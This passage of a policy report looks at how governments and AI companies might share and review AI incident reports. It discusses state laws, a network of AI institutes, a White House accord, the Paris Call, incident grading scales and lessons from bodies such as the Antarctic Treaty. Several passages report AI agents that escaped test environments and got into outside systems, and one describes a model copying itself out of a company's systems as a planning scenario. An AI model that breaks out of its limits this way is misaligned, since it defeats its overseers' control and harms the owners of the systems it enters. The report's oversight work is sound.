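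So a report filed in California can reach the Australian government only through the US federal government, and neither California nor the federal government has to pass it on. No general federal law requires developers to report AI incidents. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, New York's new office can accept federal rules as an alternative way of reporting. If the federal government wrote such rules, it could include terms for sharing reports with other governments, and companies would have one form to fill in. New York's office can also write its own rules, and should at least say what will happen when a foreign government asks for a report.

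The EU is better prepared, at least in law. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, where necessary, if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. The parties therefore have to negotiate that agreement before an incident. A standard agreement for all ten members of NAAIMES would save them from negotiating up to 45 separate agreements between pairs of members.

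Some institutes already have agreements to exchange information, but these may not mention incidents. *Australia and Canada agree strengthen cooperation AI safety*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the two governments' plan to exchange information on AI technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations through their safety institutes. An official could reasonably treat an incident as information about a risk, but under pressure from a developer's lawyers would want a clause that explicitly covers incidents, sets out who may read the report and forbids its use in a lawsuit.

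The quickest lawful route will often be for the developer to send a copy itself. California's law limits what the state may do with a report, but it doesn't stop a company from sending the same report to the institutes in London and Tokyo. NAAIMES could publish a form and an address for this without waiting for any legislature, though companies could choose not to use them.

When a company withholds evidence of an incident, its employees are the main alternative source. SB 53 protects employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a serious danger. It does not similarly protect employees who report to a foreign institute. To be protected, an engineer in San Francisco who is worried about people in Australia would have to tell an American official and rely on that official to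 pass the warning on.

### Sharing between companies

The companies also have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information on weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access, and dangerous capabilities.

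This could be much faster than going through governments, because the engineer who receives the information can act on it. Companies may also speak more freely when no regulator is present. But all six of these companies are American, which leaves out developers such as Mistral and DeepSeek. The agreement covers exchange between companies, so governments depend on a member or the Forum to pass anything on. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the members share.

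It would be useful for a government to know when one member of such an exchange warned the others, what general kind of fault the warning concerned and how many of them had checked for it. The government does not need to see the full exchange. The Forum could give NAAIMES these details every quarter without naming the company. If it reported no warnings in a year with several known incidents, officials would have good reason to ask why.

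### The auditors promised in Washington

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The controls are meant to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, which is roughly what happened in the summer.

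The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to a White House statement in CNA (2026), they are to do the following:

- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for the controls and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance

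The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards are ready. That is manageable because they can begin by learning how the company keeps its logs. But five or six auditors who start with different clients and no common standard will probably produce reports that nobody can compare. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, and they could settle this at those meetings.

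The larger difficulty is that the auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and the accord does not require the committee to tell the government, other companies or the public. An auditor could find the cause of an incident in January, and another company that was never told could have the same incident in March. The accord does make the first step, gathering evidence inside the company, more reliable, because an outsider will check whether the company's monitoring works.

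The auditors would be much more useful for incident review if their contracts with the companies authorized them to send a short summary of every serious incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American member of NAAIMES, and to tell other clients about a fault in general terms. Contracts with evaluators such as Irregular should include the same clause. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University has proposed that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and keep sensitive findings about security weaknesses confidential, according to Biometric Update. Disclosing conflicts would be important here because an evaluator whose own test set-up caused the incident has a reason to blame the model.

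A federal task force may take this further. President Trump announced it on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on the opportunities and risks of AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, just after the companies' deadlines.

### When the tester is a government

The UK AI Security Institute has had an incident in one of its own tests, so a review body needs to cover government testers as well as companies. Government testers run capable models in the same kinds of closed environment, sometimes with the safeguards weakened, and can make the same mistakes.

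The American state laws would not cover government institutes that only test other people's models. California's duty to report applies to developers that have trained or started to train a frontier model. The White House accord covers only companies that signed it. An institute that loses control of a model would therefore report mainly to its own ministry, which has an interest in protecting the institute's reputation.

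Britain coordinates NAAIMES, so if members sent incident reports to the coordinator, British officials would handle reports on British tests. The network could avoid this by naming a second member, such as Canada, to receive any report that involves the coordinator. Institutes that report their own failures will also find it easier to ask developers to do the same, since a developer may be reluctant to share its logs with an institute that has kept quiet about an escape in its own tests.

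### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Élysée published the resulting declaration that evening in *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text with a list of signatories.

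Under the third of its three commitments, which concerns incidents, governments, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The signatories call rapid alerts essential and want to build them on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. This is sensible because national cybersecurity teams already answer urgent messages at night, and an AI agent breaking into a computer looks to the victim much like any other intruder.

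In the next paragraph, which is more cautious, the signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents. They also recognize the value of companies and governments sharing timely information, among themselves and with each other, on serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. They see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but have not yet agreed that they need one. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they will study the creation of such a mechanism, which is slightly stronger than the text.

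Even so, the phrase "AI control incidents" improves on the American state laws because it would cover an agent that got into a foreign computer and did no damage. The reference to early signs of harm could also cover near misses, which companies have the least reason to report and from which others can learn without anyone having been harmed.

#### Who signed

The lists of signatories disagree.

| List | Governments | Companies |
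|---|---|---|
| Canada's announcement, as A Haber gives it | Six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway | Ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia |
| Dutch government, morning of 10 November | Nine: the same six with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | Nine: the same without Sakana AI |
| Stanciuc, evening of 10 November | The same six | The same ten |

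The first row is from Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which also lists the civil society groups LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. The last row is from Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Late signatures don't easily explain the difference, even though the Call is open to new signatories. The Dutch list dates all nine governments' signatures to 9 November, and the shorter list was still in use that evening.

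It seems more likely that the Dutch list mixes attendees with signatories. ABC Color reports that the French presidency included the leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom among the participants. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister supported more exchange on assessing risks but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Six governments is the safer count until France publishes a dated list. Canadian officials, for example, should be able to check whether Britain has promised to share alerts without having to ask the British government.

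The United States and China did not sign the Call, although Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI is not on any of the lists. So the two companies whose incidents involved the same evaluator have not promised under the Call to share what they learned, while OpenAI and Anthropic have. Hugging Face, a victim of one of this year's incidents, also signed, as did the developer responsible for that incident.

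#### Whether it lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Libnanews reports that the French communiqué includes no timetable or penalties, and BetaKit says it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

The criticism is fair, especially of the developers' promises. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices", so a company could keep its promise without changing much. Penalties matter less for alerts, because governments already want to receive them. But the Call sets no threshold or deadline for alerts and names no office to handle them. Its signatories could agree on all three at one meeting of technical officials, and pressing them to do so would be more useful than pressing for sanctions they are unlikely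 to accept.

In September, 22 other leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Singapore, had asked for more in a separate Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the United States and China again did not sign. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and asks UN members to explore a new international institution. Singapore's foreign minister then proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards that would start with comparable tests and cross-border incident reporting. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had backed the idea. A convention would take years, but the Paris signatories could begin exchanging reports next month.

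Mengesha proposes a more ambitious cooperation mechanism, in which a public authority would keep a set of scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems. Developers, cloud companies and governments would each file a plan describing what would make them act and what they would do. The authority would look for gaps in the plans and conflicts between them. Companies could also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

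Filing plans in advance would be useful because two companies might discover that each expects the other to warn the cloud provider. But an authority that collects bonds and judges plans needs legal powers and staff. A group of officials could run a simpler version in which members exchange plans for two or three scenarios a year and discuss the differences. Britain might take this up, since Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants AI to be prominent when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

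### Making reports comparable

Even if the reports arrive, officials have to be able to compare them. Nuclear regulators share an incident scale that lets an official in one country quickly understand how serious an event in another is. Mengesha cites it as a model but warns that AI incidents fit less neatly into categories. For example, a break-in could lead to a biological accident, or psychological harm could build up slowly among vulnerable users.

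The existing definitions of an AI incident don't match. The World Internet Conference defines an incident by its consequences, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or lost property. That would exclude near misses, although the Conference also considers it important to share them. It finds that some of the most evident gaps are in incident reporting, post-incident review and cross-border exchange. The Paris signatories include early signs of harm but give no definitions.

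One solution is to grade control and harm separately. The scales below are illustrative.

| Grade | Control | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system stayed within its limits | None known |
| 1 | It went beyond them but did not get into anyone else's systems | Cost or inconvenience |
| 2 | It got into an outside system, and the developer has stopped it | Serious harm to people or an essential service |
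| 3 | The developer can't confirm that it has stopped it | Many deaths or very large losses |

On these scales, the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare access and the Anthropic cases are all a 2 for control. For harm, the Hugging Face attack is probably a 1 and the Medicare access is a 0, as far as anyone knows. The Anthropic cases are probably a 1 for harm, since software from one of them ran on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency. A body that reviewed incidents graded 2 or above would therefore have reviewed all of these if it used the control scale and none if it used the harm scale. Officials might still disagree about a grade, so each report should include the facts behind it.

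California's form is a poor basis for comparison because it asks for only four things: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved use of a model inside the company. It doesn't ask what caused the incident. Biometric Update observes that the risk from an autonomous system depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model. A form for shared review should therefore ask for those, along with:

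- when the incident began and ended, when the developer noticed, and when it told those affected
- who noticed first
- which controls failed, and which ones worked
- who designed and ran the test, including any outside evaluator
- what the developer has changed since

The question about the evaluator would have linked Meta's and Google's cases as soon as both forms arrived. The companies may not want their competitors to know whom they hire, so the coordinator could replace each evaluator's name with a code. Members would see that evaluator E7 appears in two reports and could ask the coordinator to contact it. There are only a handful of evaluators, so some readers will guess who E7 is, but that is a fairly small drawback compared with the benefit of finding a fault that several companies share.

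Processing the forms would not take much work. If developers sent 20 reports a year and two officials each spent half a day on every report, the reading would take 20 person-days. Questioning the developers and writing a summary for the members might take another ten. Collecting logs and interviewing engineers after a serious case would take far longer, so the group should probably do that for only two or three cases a year.

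NAAIMES could test the form on the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, since both companies have already published accounts of them and have signed the Paris Call. The companies would mostly need to fill in the missing dates. Google and Meta could also complete the form without signing anything.

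## How such bodies fail and when to add permanent staff

Bodies without permanent staff often fail gradually, without anyone deciding to abandon the work. For example, officials can agree on an incident form and then slowly stop filling it in. Members may notice late, because each government sees mainly its own part of the work.

### Signs of failure

The easiest failure to spot is that meetings lapse. A host postpones a plenary, nobody sets a new date, and a year goes by. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organization, lapsed because of its rotating chair. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) recounts that the Union met until 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency. Algeria tried to revive it with a summit in 2001, but Morocco's foreign minister stayed away and the meeting collapsed. The members did not meet in full again until 2012. The Union has a secretariat,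 so having one doesn't guarantee meetings.

Other failures can happen while a body still meets on schedule. The agenda may shift with each host's interests, as it has at the AI summits. Members may repeat the same text year after year, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group has done on India's application. Reports may go unread, which is hard to detect because the governments that sent them have kept their promise to report.

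These bodies also lose knowledge when officials change jobs, and may be left with test reports that no current member can explain. Suppose three engineers run a joint test of an AI model, and each has a one-in-three chance of changing jobs in any year. The probability that all three have left is about 17 percent after two years and 52 percent after four.

A coordinator could use the list below to check for these failures before each plenary. The warning levels are examples, and a group should set its own once it has a year or two of records.

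| Failure | What to measure | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings lapse | Time since the last plenary, and the share of members that sent someone able to take decisions | 50 percent longer than planned, or fewer than two thirds of members |
| The agenda follows the host | Share of last year's unfinished subjects that are on this year's agenda | Below 80 percent |
| Texts don't change | Share of commitments in the latest statement that are new, revised or reported as complete | Below 25 percent, twice in a row |
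| Reports go unread | Share of reports that received a written question or reply within 60 days | Below 50 percent |
| Knowledge leaves | Share of working group members who have served for two years or more | Below one third |
| Promises slip | Share of agreed actions closed by the next meeting | Below 60 percent |

The last item is the most useful, but members can improve the figure by agreeing only to easy actions. So the coordinator should also list the oldest open actions and explain why each is still open.

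Whether more staff would help depends on why agreed actions remain unfinished. Suppose members agree on 20 actions and complete 12 by the next plenary. If five of the other eight are unfinished because nobody had time, extra staff could raise the completion rate from 60 percent to 85 percent. If only one is unfinished for lack of time and members disagree about the other seven, extra staff could raise the rate to only 65 percent.

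### Research on which organizations survive

Gray's study is the best evidence on organizations that exist but do little. It covers 70 organizations that promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. She classed an organization as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard model predicted from factors such as their size and distance apart. It was a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than predicted. It was dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or described it as inactive. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

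She also found that organizations were more likely to be alive if their secretariat staff had more independence in practice or their offices were in more attractive cities. She measured attractiveness by the extra pay the US State Department gives employees for working in a difficult place, on the theory that good staff avoid such cities. The Caribbean Community, for example, put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, for political reasons when the country was fairly well off. Conditions there later worsened, and a 2012 review found that the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts.

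Hardship pay measures staff quality only indirectly. It may also reflect regional problems that hold back trade regardless of staff quality, although Gray's results changed little when she allowed for differences between regions. Trade is also a demanding test, because a secretariat can't make companies export.

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) links the survival of international organizations mainly to the size of their secretariats. Of a sample of 150 organizations that existed at some time between 1815 and 2014, 89 still existed in 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a new organization and 9 had merged into an existing one. The paper uses a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the risk of death at a given age. Across versions of the model, having more than 50 staff was associated with a 77 to 90 percent lower risk of death.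 Only four organizations of that size died, among them the League of Nations.

Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that powerful states may pay for large staffs in the organizations they want to keep. They also had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. They coded an organization without an exact number as small if the literature gave no sign of a large staff. Some large organizations that failed may therefore have been counted as small, which would exaggerate the benefit of a large staff.

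*What Kills International Organizations?*, which uses data from 1815 to 2016, instead identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. The two findings are compatible if a large staff helps an organization survive outside shocks, and Debre and Dijkstra argue that these mostly kill small organizations.

These results apply only partly to informal bodies. Both Gray's study and Debre and Dijkstra's include only organizations with a secretariat, so neither compares organizations with staff to those without. An AI network that hired five people would still be far below the 50-person threshold. Survival is also a poor measure of success, because the organizations Gray calls zombies survive too, and employees have their own reasons to keep an organization open after it has stopped being useful.

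Gray accepts that a body may need no staff if its members only have to coordinate. Shared testing methods fit that description better than incident reporting does, because a government may gain by not reporting an incident.

Debre and Dijkstra found that flexibility in an organization's written rules, such as clauses on amendment and withdrawal, had no detectable effect on its survival. This is a small warning to governments that value informal bodies for their flexibility, though having flexible clauses in a treaty is different from having no treaty.

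### Why members delegate more over time

Limits on delegation are one of the main attractions of informal bodies, yet their members often delegate more over time. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) examines why. In Vabulas and Snidal's dataset, almost twice as many informal bodies had become more formal by 2017 as had ended.

Growth is one likely reason such bodies add permanent staff. Hooghe and Marks (2014) argue that states delegate to manage the effort of cooperating, which is greater in organizations with more members and broader remits. A network of ten members has 45 pairs of governments that may need to deal with each other, and a network of 20 has 190. *Discovering Cooperation* adds that an open-ended founding agreement lets members take on new problems as they arise, and the extra work then creates a demand for staff.

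Hooghe and Marks also point out that an organization can have a strong secretariat and still let every member keep its veto, so governments that worry about being outvoted don't have to refuse permanent staff.

### The Antarctic Treaty's first 43 years without a secretariat

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 to keep the continent peaceful and open to science. Seven of them claimed parts of it, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The treaty is binding, but for decades its members ran it like an informal organization. They first met in Canberra in 1961, then about every two years until 1994, when the meetings became annual. They took turns hosting in alphabetical order and made decisions by consensus, and the host handled the documents and translation.

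Britain and others proposed a permanent secretariat during the Antarctic Treaty negotiations, and at the first meeting South Africa suggested a small office. Argentina, Australia and Chile were wary because an independent body might weaken their territorial claims. *The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty at 20* (Arpi, 2026) is the main account of this history.

Pressure on the Antarctic Treaty's members grew in the 1980s. Brazil, China and India joined the decision-making members, arguments about mining intensified, and Malaysia led a group of developing countries that challenged the treaty at the United Nations. In 1985 the members formally acknowledged that they needed some permanent administration. The environmental protocol of 1991 gave them much more work, and in 1992 they agreed to set up a secretariat.

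They then spent nine years deciding where to put it. Argentina, which had opposed a secretariat as recently as 1991, offered Buenos Aires in 1992. The United States offered Washington but withdrew the offer in 1994. Most members supported Buenos Aires, but Britain feared that Argentina would use the office to strengthen its rival claim. Australia proposed Hobart as a compromise in 1998, and several governments, including China's, replied that the office should be in South America.

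Britain dropped its objection in July 2001. According to Hansard (2001), it did so in response to Argentina's promise to strengthen the civilian side of its Antarctic science program. A British official quoted in MercoPress' *Antarctic Secretariat* (2001) expected to keep up "gentle pressure" on Argentina while the office was being set up. Britain's objection, which arose from a territorial dispute, had delayed an archive and a translation service for years.

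Antarctic Treaty members adopted the founding text for a permanent secretariat in 2003, and its office opened on 1 September 2004. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty Secretariat open for business*, the first head, Johannes Huber, had represented the Netherlands at the previous five treaty meetings, so he already knew the people and the arguments. Members funded the office through voluntary contributions until the founding text took legal effect.

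The office is still small, with an executive secretary, a deputy and eight other staff. It answers to the members' meeting, and it can't interpret the treaty, check whether members comply with it or speak for them elsewhere without permission.

The Antarctic Treaty's secretariat has most clearly improved record-keeping. The Australian Parliament's *Establishment of the Antarctic Treaty Secretariat* notes that no central office kept the records before 2004, and their quality depended on the host country. The secretariat's staff have since put the documents from 1961 onward into one public archive. They also standardize papers, translate them into four languages, and run an electronic system for members to exchange information. Arpi argues that this work helps smaller and newer members most, because they can't easily keep such records themselves.

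There is less evidence that the members make better decisions. Arpi's assessment is qualitative and doesn't compare results before and after 2004. An Australian official told the parliamentary committee that the office had improved the flow of information within five months, but Australia had favored a secretariat. Members have recently failed to agree on special protection for emperor penguins and on giving Canada a vote. They had negotiated the 1991 protocol, their most ambitious environmental agreement, without any permanent staff.

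### The European security conference

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe gained staff much faster. It began in the 1970s as a series of meetings among 35 states from both sides of the Cold War, with no treaty or permanent office. The host country organized each main meeting, and one in Madrid lasted almost three years. In November 1990, with the Cold War ending, leaders meeting in Paris decided to create a small secretariat in Prague, a conflict prevention center in Vienna and an elections office in Warsaw. All three opened within a year.

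The members avoided an Antarctic-style dispute by dividing the work among three cities and acting without a new treaty. This made coordination harder, and they later moved the main secretariat to Vienna. The body became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in 1995 and sent staff to observe elections and monitor conflicts. But it still decides by consensus. In 2023 Russia blocked Estonia from chairing it the following year, and members failed to agree on an annual budget for several years after 2021.

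### Steps between no staff and a secretariat

A group of AI institutes can add staff in stages, and the stages don't have to come in a fixed order.

| Step | Who does the work | What it helps with | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconded team | Three officials on loan from different members | Late papers, lost knowledge, unread reports | Lack of time is the main reason for open actions at two plenaries in a row |
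| Small support unit | Five to ten people with a shared budget, housed by a member or an existing organization | Archives, translation, support for smaller members | The work has outgrown what one government will pay for |
| Incident duty desk | About five people working in shifts | Urgent messages at any hour | Members miss more than one test message in three months |

The three seconded officials should serve for three years and start a year apart, so that two people who know the work remain whenever one leaves. At 220 working days each, they could supply 660 person-days a year. The illustrative network described earlier needs 245 for coordination, which would leave 415 for chasing reports and following up incidents. The officials would still depend on their own governments for their next jobs, so they might hesitate to embarrass those governments.

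A support unit can stay small even when the membership is fairly large. Debre and Dijkstra report that the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, has 13 staff for 42 members. Deciding how to pay for the unit is harder. Antarctic members contribute half the budget in equal shares and half according to the scale of their activities there, adjusted for what they can afford.

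Suppose ten AI institutes split half of the unit's budget equally and the other half by computing power. A country with 80 percent of the members' total computing power would pay 5 percent of the budget through the first half and 40 percent through the second, or 45 percent altogether. The unit would lose almost half its income if that country left, so the members should probably cap any single contribution at about a fifth of the budget.

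A shared duty desk that handles only incidents would let a government warn nine others with one message, which their night operations centers could receive. It would also cost much less than ten separate desks, which would need about 50 people. It would suit governments that trust one another. For a channel between the United States and China, two national desks are more realistic, because neither government is likely to send sensitive details through staff it doesn't control.

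### Staffed and treaty-based alternatives for AI

The World AI Cooperation Organisation is the closest to a conventional treaty body. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the signatories include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai.

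The Shanghai organization gives many countries without large AI developers a seat from the start, and the Chinese government clearly wants it to succeed. Its founders also settled the location at the beginning, which the Antarctic members failed to do. But choosing Shanghai so early makes it look like China's organization, and the United States has not signed. Staff there would have little chance of getting logs from American developers, so the organization could help with training and shared terms but probably not with reviewing most of the incidents of 2026.

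The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of two newer United Nations bodies, has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate. It published its first report in July 2026 and is preparing shorter papers on subjects such as child safety. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. This makes it easier for rival governments to accept the panel's findings. But an annual report comes too rarely to warn anyone about a runaway agent, and a panel that avoids recommendations won't set a limit on acceptable risk.

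The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state, so it has a stronger claim to represent the world than NAAIMES, which has ten members. The Dialogue can use UN staff, but it is currently less permanent than NAAIMES because it has no mandate to meet after its next session, due in New York in May 2027. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized were mostly positive about the first session, although some found it abstract and were unsure what would come next.

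At an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held together on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a stronger arrangement, an international framework to manage AI risks with credible and independent oversight. He also wanted countries to use comparable assessments and common terms and to share lessons from serious incidents, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). The Brussels Times reported that he wanted governments to establish the framework by next year.

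Independent oversight is the hardest thing for member-run bodies to provide, so Guterres has identified the right gap. But a year is a very short time to agree on powers, money and access to developers' evidence. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

On 1 December, several European Union ministers called for closer international cooperation on AI safety. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report, says Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to take a common position and start work on an international agreement. Hungary had earlier proposed putting outside evaluators in laboratories that develop advanced models. France's digital minister wanted Europe to play an important part in shaping safety rules, and Estonia's stressed a shared understanding of new risks.

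The EU is well placed to start because it already has an AI Office with staff and legal powers, and companies want access to its market. An agreement with binding duties could also give incident reviewers a right to evidence that they now have to request. However, the ministers have not produced a text, and the EU can't make the American or Chinese government join. Germany's minister said on the same occasion that Europe must catch up in developing advanced models, which suggests that the EU will have to weigh safety against other aims in any position it takes.

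### Delay and capture

Governments that want permanent staff could lose years negotiating for them. The Antarctic office opened 12 years after the members agreed they needed it. Leaders at the European security conference set up offices within a year, but political conditions were unusually favorable and the offices were small, with limited powers. An AI body could follow that example by starting with seconded officials and negotiating the treaty separately, so that testing doesn't have to wait.

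The other worry is capture, in which staff come to serve someone other than the membership as a whole. A host government can influence who gets hired, and a large contributor can threaten to stop paying. Staff can also protect themselves, and Debre and Dijkstra cite research on how the World Health Organization resisted outside pressure by playing its member states off against one another.

Permanent staff who examine AI incidents may face conflicts of interest that an archivist for the Antarctic Treaty wouldn't. The people best able to do this work can often earn far more at the companies they would be examining, and an engineer who hopes to work for a developer next year may be reluctant to criticize it. A waiting period before staff can join a developer would help, but a long one would put off good applicants. Six months might be a workable compromise, combined with a rule that staff don't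 handle cases involving a recent or prospective employer.

A national coordinator can be captured just as permanent staff can, and nobody may notice if that coordinator holds the only complete set of files. With or without permanent staff, members can limit this risk by giving at least two other governments full copies of the records and publishing who pays each person who handles incident reports.
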